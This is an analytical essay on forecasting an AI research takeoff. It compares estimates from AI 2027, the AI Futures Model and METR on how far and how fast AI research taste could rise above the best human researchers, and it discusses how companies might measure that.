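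One guess at how far the limit lies above today's best researchers uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. By analogy, the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their more typical colleagues. If there were 1,000 Earths, or a million, one of them might then have a researcher with about ten times the research taste of the best one alive, which is roughly the level of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR).

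The remaining factor of 100 in the thousandfold increase would have to come from nonhuman minds. Human brains are all variations on one design, whereas AI developers can change a system's size, architecture and learning algorithm. The forecasters call this reasoning highly speculative. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can't stand, then wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

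### Whether returns fall near the top

The best evidence that returns to ability barely diminish near the top of the human range is the survey of 12 people described earlier. It found that one standard deviation (SD) of ability adds 1.01 or 0.95 times as much taste near the top as it does on average from the median up.

But a low ceiling would hardly affect that ratio. If taste follows an S-shaped curve, each SD multiplies it by a steady factor at first and by less and less as it approaches the ceiling. The ratio would then be about 0.95 with a ceiling of only three to five times the top researcher's taste, and almost exactly 1 with a ceiling of 1,000 times. We can't tell these cases apart from twelve people's guesses about their colleagues, although the lower ceiling would put the SIAR out of reach.

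### A thousand Earths

The bell curve that the forecasters use elsewhere provides a check on the claim about 1,000 Earths. In the AI Futures Model, each SD multiplies taste by about 1.53. The best person in a profession of two million is about 4.9 SDs above the median. The best from 1,000 such Earths would be about 6.1 SDs above it, with only 1.7 times the taste of the best researcher on this Earth. The best from a million Earths would have 2.6 times as much. Finding someone with ten times the taste would take more than 10^18 Earths.

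A wider spread of ability doesn't change the result much. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's highest estimate, the top researcher is about 32 times as good as the worldwide median, so each standard deviation multiplies ability by about 2. The best researcher from a thousand Earths would then be 2.4 times as good as the best living researcher, and the best from a million Earths about 5 times as good.

The claim could still hold if outstanding researchers were much more common than a bell curve implies. For 1,000 times as many people to produce someone ten times better, each tenfold increase in population would have to multiply the best person's taste by about 2.15. If the same rule held inside a company of 1,000, the top researcher would be 4.6 times as good as one at the 90th percentile. That can't be right, because the model puts the top researcher at only 3.7 times the median.

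Redwood Research's Greenblatt also thinks human variation probably ends at around 7 to 9 SDs above the median, at least without aggressive genetic engineering. If he is right, the best possible human in the same profession would have 2.4 to 5.7 times the taste of the best living one. The AI Futures Model's SIAR is 9.3 SDs above the median of a company's staff, who are already better than the median member of the profession, so it is probably beyond anything a human brain could do.

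Lindy's law doesn't strongly support the claim either. Suppose the best living researcher is equally likely to be anywhere on a log scale between the median researcher and the human limit. There is then a 1/(1 + k) chance that the remaining distance to the limit is more than k times the distance from the median to the best researcher. A SIAR is two median-to-best gaps above the best researcher, so k is 2 and the chance that a human could be that good is one in three. If there is room for a SIAR, that room is more likely to come from minds built differently from ours.

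### Room above the human brain

Davidson and Houlden of Forethought tried to measure the room for improvement in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training efficiency. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 floating-point operations, and they assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28, which would make it four OOMs less efficient than a person. To allow for errors in both figures, they use a range of two to six OOMs.

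They then list the ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in humans.

| Improvement on human learning | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| No need to obey the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best human genetic variations | 3 to 10 |
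| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper end was extremely high and might count some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. They say this estimate is the most uncertain in their model.

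The largest item rests on the Chinchilla result, which suggests that a language model learns most efficiently from about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. The brain has about 10^14 connections, but Davidson and Houlden count only one data point per second over 30 years, or about 10^9. If the same rule applied to brains, a person would need about two million times as much data. But someone who is looking and listening probably takes in much more than one token's worth of information per second, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may not follow the rule at all.

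The estimate for genetic variation doesn't fit well with Greenblatt's exchange rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM. Davidson and Houlden suggest that combining the best human mutations might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points, or about 6.7 SDs, yet they count this as at most one OOM. At Greenblatt's rate, the same gain would take between five and six OOMs. If their figure is more accurate, the highest milestones need far fewer OOMs than the earlier conversions implied.

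A bigger problem with using the total as a measure of headroom is that most of the items in the table show how an AI could reach a person's level with less computation. To become much better than people, it would have to use the saved computation for further training, and the benefit depends on whether extra effective compute still improves research taste at that level. Davidson and Houlden assume that it does.

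### Why the ceiling might be low

The available experiments limit how far research taste can improve. Suppose one in 20 of the best researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, and all improvements are equally valuable. A perfect researcher, whose every experiment succeeded, would be only 20 times better. That limit would allow a SIAR but not an ASI. The limit could be a thousandfold only if the best researchers also miss much more valuable experiments, or could learn the same things from much smaller ones.

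Some ideas in AI have been worth far more than hundreds of routine adjustments, and a better researcher could think of experiments that nobody else would propose. In early 2024, Lifland built a model with a pool of possible experiments, each with its own value and time to implement. Estimates of how widely those values vary would help show how far ability can rise above the best human researchers, but Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in 2025 that they hadn't found time to explore this approach in detail.

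Some questions take many runs to answer, however skilled the researcher, because the results are noisy. Suppose a new training method is 0.5% better than the old one, but results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1%. For the difference to be twice its standard error, a researcher has to run each method 32 times. Someone with excellent taste might find a less noisy test or decide that the question isn't worth answering, but they can't get a reliable answer from two runs of the original test.

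The limits also differ between fields. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't play it better. Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-by-day weather forecasts at about two weeks, because small errors in the initial measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Go programs, however, play far better than the best human. Greenblatt suggests judging a field by the gap between its good practitioners, around 2 SDs above the mean, and its best ones. The gap is large in AI research, so he doesn't expect returns to fall immediately above the human range. But an AI 6 SDs above the best human would be further from that person than that person is from the median, and he thinks returns could plausibly fall steeply well before that point.

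A low ceiling in one field needn't limit what an AI can achieve, because it can often reach its goal some other way. The ceiling matters more for the definition of ASI, which requires an AI's lead over the best human to be twice the best human's lead over the median at virtually all cognitive tasks. Suppose the median proofreader catches 90% of errors and the best catches 99%. The best is 1.1 times as good, so an ASI would have to be 1.1² = 1.21 times as good as the best and catch 120% of errors, which is impossible. If the forecaster counts missed errors instead, the median misses 10% and the best 1%, so an ASI would have to miss at most 0.01%. Whether an AI can meet the definition in such jobs therefore depends on the choice of scale, which the definition doesn't specify.

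### The ceilings in the models

Forecasting models usually express the ceiling as a limit on software efficiency. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Epoch AI's GATE model assumes by default that software can become at most 10,000 times more efficient than today, while Davidson's 2023 model allows a factor of 10^12. They consider GATE's figure far too low but don't calculate a better one. Such limits can rest on very little evidence. For example, the default range for the cap on algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* comes from an internal poll.

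The AI Futures Model also limits research taste. In its last stage, AI levels off at what the developers call the limits of intelligence. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, these limits slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on the time to reach ASI, which implies that the model usually places them above ASI. In some simulations, however, the intelligence explosion fizzles out before ASI, and AI needs more compute to reach it.

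The software ceilings can be converted into gains in taste using the AI Futures Model's estimate that taste grows as effective compute to the power 0.248. A thousandfold gain in taste then takes about 12 OOMs of effective compute, so Davidson's 2023 ceiling roughly agrees with Kokotajlo and Lifland's claim. Davidson and Houlden start from an AI that matches a company's existing researchers. Getting from the median researcher to the best takes about 2.3 OOMs, so that much has to be subtracted from their range before converting it.

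| Ceiling on software | OOMs left above the best human | Highest taste (top researcher = 1) | Room for a SIAR (10.6)? | Room for ASI (about 200)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE's default | At most 4 | 10 | No, narrowly | No |
| 6 OOMs after full automation | 3.7 | 8 | No | No |
| 11 OOMs after full automation | 8.7 | 140 | Yes | No |
| 16 OOMs after full automation | 13.7 | 2,500 | Yes | Yes |
| Davidson's 2023 default | At most 12 | 950 | Yes | Yes |

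Davidson and Houlden treat every distance between 6 and 16 OOMs as equally likely. By this conversion, software alone would have about a 95% chance of being able to produce a SIAR, a 44% chance for an ASI, and a 17% chance of reaching Kokotajlo and Lifland's thousandfold. Their "at least" is therefore hard to justify from this estimate. The conversion assumes that each OOM keeps adding as much taste as it did in the human range. At the lowest rate considered earlier, 0.6 SDs per OOM, a SIAR takes 10 OOMs and an ASI 16.7, so even the top of the range would fall short of ASI.

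The first and last rows overstate the room for improvement, since both defaults are measured from the present and AI will use up some of that room before it matches the best researchers. If software improves by one OOM a year, as Anson Ho estimates, it would reach GATE's ceiling in four years. If AI used five of Davidson's 12 OOMs to match the best researchers, the remaining seven would allow about 54 times the top researcher's taste, enough for a SIAR but not for ASI.

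A ceiling also slows progress long before AI reaches it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the returns to software research fall by an equal amount with each doubling of efficiency and reach zero at the ceiling. If returns start at the median of 1.2, they drop below 1, the point at which progress stops accelerating, after a sixth of the distance, or about two of the 11 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden warn that returns might instead stay high until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit, or fall even earlier because further gains need enormous experiments.

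*AI 2027* has its own ceiling, a limit of one million on the AI R&D progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they put little effort into that figure and that the story would be basically the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000, which is half the 2,000 they assign to ASI. If an ASI were still possible at 1,000, the step from SIAR to ASI would take only about two and a half weeks longer under the formula used earlier for their calendar times. But if the ceiling limits the AI's ability, the AI might never become an ASI.

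More and better chips could raise an AI above a ceiling that applies only to software. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that better chips could add about 6 OOMs of effective compute before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase a bit. Making more chips could add about 5 more, if AI's share of the world's electricity rose 100-fold and solar power on Earth increased the total energy supply 3,000-fold. These 11 OOMs are almost three times GATE's allowance for software, and at the same rate of conversion they would allow for ASI even under GATE's ceiling. But they would take far longer to arrive than a better algorithm, and they wouldn't help if the limit were on research taste itself.

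## How much the forecasts depend on the size of the gaps

If AI can improve far enough beyond the best researchers to reach the highest milestones, the time it takes depends on how far apart the milestones are. In *AI 2027*, most of that distance comes from one guess, h, the number of years human researchers alone would need to get from an AI that matches their company's median researcher to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

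### One guess in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland put h at 5 years, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25. Their cubic formula converts h into the gap between the SAR and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and the same reasoning gives the gap from the SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table uses their median of 1.5 jumps for the second gap and their multipliers of 25 for the SAR, 250 for the SIAR and 2,000 for ASI.

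| h, in years | SAR to SIAR, human-only years | SIAR to ASI, human-only years | SAR to ASI, calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 16 days |
| 5 | 19 | 80 | 5 months |
| 10 | 60 | 560 | 1.9 years |
| 13 | 99 | 1,400 | 3.8 years |
| 25 | 394 | 18,000 | 36 years |

The values at the ends of the second column nearly match the published interval of 2.3 to 380 years. A 25-fold range in h becomes a 170-fold range in the first gap and a 4,000-fold range in the second, because the formula uses powers. If cumulative research grows by a factor of g between the median researcher and the SAR, it has to grow by a factor of g² to reach the SIAR and by another factor of g³ to reach ASI. Doubling h from 5 to 10 years makes the total time 4.4 times as long, whereas halving every multiplier would only double it.

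Assuming a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, the forecast's median date for the SIAR is November 2027, with an 80% interval from May 2027 to 2034. The median for ASI is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100.

The forecasts are much less sensitive to the size of the lowest gap, from SC to SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval of 1.5 to 10 human-only years for this gap converts to between two months and one year of calendar time. Their forecast therefore gives a fairly narrow range for how soon a company with an SC would automate the rest of AI research, but a very wide range for the milestones after that.

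Forecasters also have to judge how much probability to give late outcomes. The three FutureSearch forecasters put the gap from SAR to SIAR at 1.75 to 27 human-only years, which corresponds to an h between about 0.8 and 6.3. Even at the top of that range, the AI gets from SAR to ASI in eight months under the published multipliers. FutureSearch still expected a slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, because it thought AI would speed up research less.

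### The feedback loop in the AI Futures Model

The model that replaced this forecast in December 2025 calculates the gaps by simulating a feedback loop, instead of using h. A company's research effort is its research taste multiplied by its experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments. Accumulated research effort raises software efficiency, which is multiplied by training compute to give effective compute. An AI with more effective compute has better taste, which raises research effort again.

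Lifland told AXRP that two numbers matter most for a very fast takeoff. The first, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. To raise software efficiency by one order of magnitude (OOM), a company must raise its accumulated research by β OOMs. The second, m, is how many OOMs of taste the AI gains from each OOM of efficiency. If m is greater than β, software improves faster and faster without more chips.

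With Lifland's median parameters, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. If only taste improves, while chips and coding stay the same, doubling software efficiency takes 24% more accumulated research (2^0.315 = 1.24). The doubling also makes taste 19% better (2^0.248 = 1.19), so the company does research 19% faster. The next doubling needs 24% more work than the last one, but research is only 19% faster, so it takes about 5% longer.

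The AI Futures Project states this result in terms of AI R&D uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software progress. If only taste improves, uplift doubles whenever taste does, which takes 1/0.248, or about four, doublings of efficiency. Four steps that are each 5% longer than the one before add up to about 20%. In general, each doubling of uplift takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the last, and here b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.2. A value below 1 means acceleration, which the group calls a taste-only singularity.

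For *AI 2027*, the group calculates a b between 0.64 and 0.78, using the older forecast's returns to research, r, in place of m/β in the formula. That r was 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, and the published medians give nearly the same figures. From SAR to SIAR, the multiplier doubles 3.3 times while cumulative research grows from 15 to 34 years, which is 1.18 doublings, so r is about 2.8. From SIAR to ASI, the multiplier doubles 3 times while research grows from 34 to 129 years, so r is 1.56. Returns fall but stay well above 1, and progress accelerates all the way to ASI. The new model's median is 0.79.

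If b stayed at 0.7, all later doublings combined would take only 2.3 times as long as the first, so uplift would become infinite in a finite time. In the simulations, the limit on how good taste can get prevents this.

### What the simulations give

Because the parameters are uncertain, successive doublings get faster in some simulations (38%) but not others, and 17% of all simulations are at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*, with a b below 0.7. The model also gives a 38% chance that the time from SC to ASI is as short as *AI 2027*'s median of about a year, though not necessarily in the same simulations. With Lifland's parameters, the median time to ASI is five years from the automated coder (AC), which is easier to reach than the SC.

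Slowing down by 5% per doubling has a small effect over gaps of this size. Going from the best researcher's taste to a SIAR's takes about 15 doublings of software efficiency. The last would take about twice as long as the first, and all 15 together would take as long as 22 doublings at the initial speed. The initial speed can therefore matter as much as whether progress accelerates.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, doubling about every five months. If full automation made that growth 25 times faster, as Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed for the SAR, the first doubling would take six days and the company would reach the SIAR in four and a half months. If growth became eight times faster, as Davidson and Houlden expected, reaching the SIAR would take 14 months. FutureSearch's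 estimates imply growth about 4.5 times faster, in which case it would take two years. Adding chips would shorten all three times.

Forecasters don't know this starting speed well. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a contributor to *AI 2027* said that nobody can observe uplift directly, so any value is an educated guess. The *AI 2027* group had since revised its estimate of what uplift was in April 2025, the month the scenario began. Because even an estimate of the recent past changed, a guess about a kind of AI that nobody has built should have a wide margin of error.

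### Why the taste slope matters most

The time from AC to ASI depends most on the taste slope, the number of standard deviations (SDs) of taste that AI gains per OOM of effective compute. The forecasters based its value on how quickly AIs had passed through the human range in other fields. The slope determines m, which affects every pass through the loop.

The next table shows how the time from the best human researcher to a SIAR changes with the slope, if it would take one year at the model's median slope. The calculation uses the same initial speed and β for every slope, and leaves out new chips and the limit on taste.

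| SDs of taste per OOM | Length of each doubling of uplift (previous one = 1) | Time from best researcher to SIAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 41 years |
| 1.2 (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.35 | 17 months |
| 1.35 (the model's median) | 1.2 | 1 year |
| 2 | 0.9 | 5 months |
| 3.5 (implied by *AI 2027*) | 0.7 | 2 months |

The threshold between slowing down and speeding up is about 1.7 SDs, only a quarter above the model's median. Evidence from exams, brains and games isn't precise enough to show which side of that threshold the true value falls on. The effects of error are also uneven, since raising the slope by half shortens the forecast by seven months, while cutting it by a little more than half adds 40 years.

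The ratio between the top and the median researcher has a similar effect. A ratio above the model's 3.70 makes each SD speed up research more, while the number of SDs to the SIAR stays the same. With *AI 2027*'s surveyed ratio of 3.25, b would be 1.33. At a ratio of about 5.3, progress would start to accelerate. The survey's figure of 6.25 is above that threshold, but it covers engineering as well as taste.

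The AI Futures Project describes its estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, a β of 0.315, as fairly aggressive. METR uses the same equation with a β between 0.3 and 1. At 0.65, the middle of that range, each doubling of efficiency would take 32% longer than the last, and the fifteenth would take almost 50 times as long as the first. The two models count research effort a little differently, so their values aren't exactly comparable, but the difference between 0.315 and 0.65 is large enough to turn a takeoff of months into one that lasts until the company has many more chips.

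The forecasts are also sensitive to the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024, because the group sets β by running its simulation through past years. If software improved faster with the same researchers and chips, the difficulty of finding new ideas must be rising more slowly. Suppose the median values correspond to METR's estimate of fivefold growth a year, but the true figure is tenfold, as Ho estimates. Then β would fall by 30%, to 0.22, which is below 0.248, and progress would seem to accelerate.

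But AIs would also have passed through the human range over more OOMs of effective compute, so each OOM would have added less taste. If chips add a factor of 2.6 a year, as METR assumes, effective compute grew by 1.41 OOMs a year, not 1.11. That lowers m by about a fifth, to 0.195, and progress would still slow down slightly. A forecaster who revises only one of the two numbers could get the wrong answer about whether progress speeds up or slows down.

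Several other parameters can stretch the time from AC to ASI beyond six and a half years:

- The taste that an AC already has. The better it is, the less the company has left to do before it has a SAR.
- The speedup from unlimited coding labour. This determines how fast research goes before AI's taste overtakes people's.
- The slowdown from having a tenth of the experiment compute. If it is large, extra labour helps less and extra chips help more.
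- The distance from a SAR to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

### Why the forecasters expect a faster takeoff than their model

Lifland's own median for the time from AC to ASI is two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half when the model came out, while the simulations give five years. Lifland raised the chance that it takes less than one year from 26% to 30%, and the chance that it takes less than three years from 43% to 60%. Most of his adjustment is therefore to the slower futures, where he expects AI's help with building chips and running the wider economy to bring ASI sooner even if software progress doesn't accelerate. He thinks that allowing for unknown errors in the model would probably make the forecast slower, but that the effects of chips and the wider economy outweigh this.

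A comparison with *AI 2027* supports shifting the slower forecasts toward faster takeoffs. The *AI 2027* forecast kept the supply of chips fixed, so its simulated takeoffs were either very quick or took decades or centuries. The new model includes growth in compute and gives both extremes less probability. But it leaves out AI's effect on chip production, and the group thinks it still gives too low a probability of reaching ASI in under ten years.

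Lifland's forecast also has a long tail. He told AXRP that his 80th percentile was probably ten years, or a bit more, so he gives about a one in five chance that superintelligence will take at least that long to arrive after an AI can replace a company's coders. In the same interview, his median date for TED-AI was three years after his median date for AC, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years. Both distributions have long tails, so subtracting one median date from the other overstates the gap.

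When takeoff starts may also affect how long it lasts. Among simulations that reach an SC in 2027, 35% have a b lower than *AI 2027*'s, compared with 17% overall. This is partly because the group assumed that an AI that improves quickly at coding also improves quickly at taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure that an early takeoff would be fast. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because companies would have vast amounts of compute by then, and the first methods to reach the milestones would use it so inefficiently that much would be left to improve.

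### Objections to the loop

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued that r is probably near or below 1 once forecasters account for research's reliance on experiment compute and data. They argued that r would soon fall below 1 even if it began above it, and they expected the whole explosion to improve software efficiency less than tenfold. The AI Futures Model estimates that a tenfold gain in efficiency would make the best AI researcher's taste 1.8 times better, whereas a SIAR needs taste about 14 times better.

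Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted these considerations in *AI 2027* but replied that r would remain significantly above 1. Eight months later, their group's median estimate of r was 0.79. They had moved most of the way to Erdil and Barnett's view that software progress would not accelerate by itself, though they still give more than a third of the probability to the possibility that it would. They still disagree about how far AI would get, because their model keeps adding chips and because progress that slows by 5% per doubling still adds up to a large advance.

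A software explosion can also be likely but run out of improvements before AI reaches the next milestone. As Kokotajlo and Lifland describe it, Davidson's 2023 model gave a 65% chance of a software explosion but a median gain of only two to three OOMs if one happened. Starting from the level of the best researcher, that gain would make research taste 3 to 5.5 times better, well short of a SIAR.

Another objection is that compute drives AI progress and better researchers don't matter much. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered with their survey on the best and the median researchers. The survey is reasonable evidence that taste matters within the human range, but it doesn't show whether the next 14-fold improvement takes months or decades, which depends on how fast AI's taste rises.

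The critic titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code behind *AI 2027* at length but covered only the forecast of when the SC would arrive. He thought the model's structure had little justification and that nobody had properly tested it against data. He showed that two curves could closely fit the same measurements, yet one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that the group had changed its model in response, but he rejected nearly all of titotal's arguments about the value of this kind of work.

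Titotal's point about curves applies even more strongly to takeoff. Forecasters of the SC can use measurements of progress towards it, but nobody has measured what happens above the best human researchers, so the slope, β and h are all extrapolated from below that level. The exercise is still useful for finding out which guesses the conclusion depends on, and this is the strongest part of Lifland's defence.

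METR's Thomas Kwa objected that the AI Futures Model's date for AC depends far too much on one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it could move AC from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo tested the model with ordinary exponential growth, AC arrived five years later, in 2034, but using the faster doubling time of recent years as well moved it to 2030.

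Kwa's simpler model doesn't use the parameter and reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. That date depends most on β and on how quickly better AI leads to more automation. It falls after 2036 only if both are unfavourable, and a β of 0.9 alone gives 2034. Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results hold up fairly well under simplification. But his model doesn't forecast takeoff, so its agreement with the larger model is little evidence about the gaps above the SAR.

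### The 2026 updates

The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, adopts a version of Kwa's suggestion. It uses estimates of coding uplift and revenue to work out how much effective compute an AC requires, instead of relying on time horizons alone. The starting date of takeoff therefore depends less on a single trend, but the change doesn't affect the slope or the ratio between top and median researchers.

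The evidence that the forecasters say would change their minds has the same limit, because it would mainly help them predict when coding will be automated. They named a METR trend that was obviously growing faster than exponentially, a solid series of uplift studies, and revenue from AI coding that was about to overtake the combined income of software engineers. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that little evidence about takeoff speeds would appear in the next year and that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than parameter values.

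An earlier AC could still shorten the gaps indirectly. Lifland expects the growth of compute and of the research workforce to slow down a lot in the 2030s. METR assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that this growth then slows gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Chips alone add 0.41 OOMs a year at the first rate and 0.1 at the last. A company that reaches the SAR in 2029 would therefore get much more help from hardware on its way to the SIAR than one that reaches it in 2045, unless AIs had sped up chip production by then.

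### Conclusions that hold for any plausible gap

Even with small returns and no acceleration, AI would probably far exceed the best human researchers within a decade or so of matching them. This conclusion holds under large changes in every number. Suppose automated researchers only kept effective compute growing at Greenblatt's ordinary rate of 1.2 OOMs a year, making up for harder ideas and slower growth in chips. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, AI would go from the best researcher to a SIAR in about four years, and from the best human to ASI in about seven. At 0.6 SDs per OOM, these would take 8 and 14 years. The exceptions are a ceiling on ability, a collapse in the growth of AI's inputs, or a decision to slow down.

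Kwa's simulations also show very large gains by 2035 without superhuman taste. *AI 2027*'s interval allows a century-long gap between SAR and ASI. That gap depends on the assumption that chips never improve or increase in number, so it is the least believable part of the forecast.

The same two milestones can be weeks or more than a decade apart, even if every input stays within a range that some careful forecaster has defended. This makes the speed of the takeoff uncertain. It is also unclear whether AI progress would accelerate after full automation, and whether anyone outside the company would have time to react between one milestone and the next.

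The forecast that made *AI 2027* famous, superintelligence about a year after the SC, is one of the results that depend on the size of the gaps. With the other inputs at their medians, that timing requires an h of no more than about 6 years, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's distribution puts the probability of that only slightly above 50%. In the AI Futures Model, that timing usually requires AI to gain taste faster than ideas get harder to find, and the median simulation narrowly fails to meet that condition.

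## Telling when AI has surpassed the best human researchers

A forecast that puts superintelligence a year after an earlier milestone is useful only if people can tell when that milestone has been reached. To recognise a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), people would have to show that an AI can do the best human researcher's whole job, including choosing what to work on. Nobody can test that directly, so companies and outside researchers rely on partial evidence, which was mixed as of November 2026. An AI had beaten human experts at designing experiments for problems that other people had chosen, but researchers at OpenAI still credited people with most of the ideas behind the company's newest models.

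### Giving up people or giving up AI

For the definitions based on a hypothetical company without its staff, the obvious test is to remove the people and see whether progress slows. A company could try this on one project by giving an AI the project's compute for three months without human direction, then comparing the results with what human teams usually achieve. Success would be weak evidence of a SAR, because the AI could still use ideas from researchers elsewhere in the company, and three good months on one project wouldn't show that it could choose next year's projects.

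OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on how AI is changing its work, reports that the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their AI coding agents for three months. In a separate question about compute, the median answer was 30% of the team's supply. A company at the automated coder (AC) threshold would give up all its software engineers before its AI, so 40% sounds well short. But the figure doesn't show which colleagues the researchers had in mind. If 40% of a team were engineers and the rest chose experiments, a team willing to lose 40% of its people might already be at the threshold.

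Researchers can also say where their ideas came from. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's specialists said that the key ideas in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Staff working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some pretraining staff had developed solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one pretraining specialist wasn't at all sure this would last.

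Researchers' own accounts of how much AI contributes are imperfect evidence, because a researcher who reads an agent's summary of twenty results and then thinks of a new experiment will probably count the idea as their own. Another source of evidence is how companies divide decisions between people and AI. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR risk assessment that looked at agents inside four leading AI companies and saw no sign that any company left its research agenda or its budget to them. That is consistent with AI still being worse at those decisions, but a company might also keep people in charge for safety reasons after they had stopped adding anything, so this evidence could arrive long after the milestone.

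### Measuring the speed-up

If the SAR had the multiplier of 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed, overall AI progress would run about twelve times faster, which would be hard to miss. Epoch estimates that its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a twelvefold speedup would mean more than 160 points a year. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Even if AI's help accounted for the whole difference between 14 and 16.4, it would have raised the pace by only 17%.

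An index of this kind is good at detecting a very fast takeoff but poor at detecting its beginning. An advance appears in the index only after a company has trained and tested a new model, and outsiders usually have to wait for the release. The index also can't separate AI's contribution from the effect of more chips. A SAR under the December 2025 definition doesn't have to be 30 times faster than people, so it might produce a much smaller jump.

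Companies therefore measure how well agents do the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, the share of tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates depend on which tasks researchers hand over. If they give harder tasks to better agents, the rates could stay flat while the agents improve a great deal.

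In September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction. A month later, its agents were completing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. These results are compatible because the intern milestone allows human supervision. They also show that a company can give an impressive name to a milestone far below an AC.

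Spending on agents has grown faster than their success rate. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth by usage used at least $23,000. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) points out that measures of activity don't by themselves show that science is progressing faster. The agents could be running many experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run.

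Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, has a measure closer to the definition of a SAR, because it concerns who leads the work. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though still under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so any tendency to overrate AI work would inflate the result. The share could also rise without AI replacing anyone. For example, if people lead 100 projects and AI makes it worthwhile to add 35 small ones that it leads itself, AI leads 26% of the total when every project counts equally, and people still lead the original 100.

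Thomas Kwa of METR lists more direct ways to measure uplift. A company can randomly assign tasks to people with and without AI, have judges assess records of real agent use, or survey its staff. For January 2026, Kwa assumed that AI had automated between a quarter and half of AI R&D tasks, which implies an uplift of 1.33 to 2 in his model. Randomised trials would be the most convincing of these methods, but they measure how much AI helps people. An AI could double everyone's speed and still be far from a SAR, which can do research without people.

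### Contests with human experts

A contest compares AI with people on the same problem under the same conditions, so nobody has to work out who contributed what. For *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at seven machine-learning engineering tasks, then set AI agents the same tasks. With a total budget of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The models included o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones, but the dependence on time still matters because a contest only shows who is better over its own length, and a researcher's job lasts for years.

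In TasteVal, the newer contest described earlier, Opus 5.5 beat the best experts with a compute multiplier of 2.3. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But when they scored the same runs by the quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, the score doubled about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

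Both trends can be real if progress within a run levels off. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score in 10 hours and spends another 30 on the last 5%. A model that is always about 5% ahead would match the expert's final score after 10 hours instead of 40, giving it a compute multiplier of 4, though its own final result would be only 5% better. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore come from models passing the flat part of the expert's curve. The compute multiplier is the right number for a takeoff model because it measures how much a fixed stock of chips can accomplish, but the final result is probably more relevant to whether AI now does better research than people.

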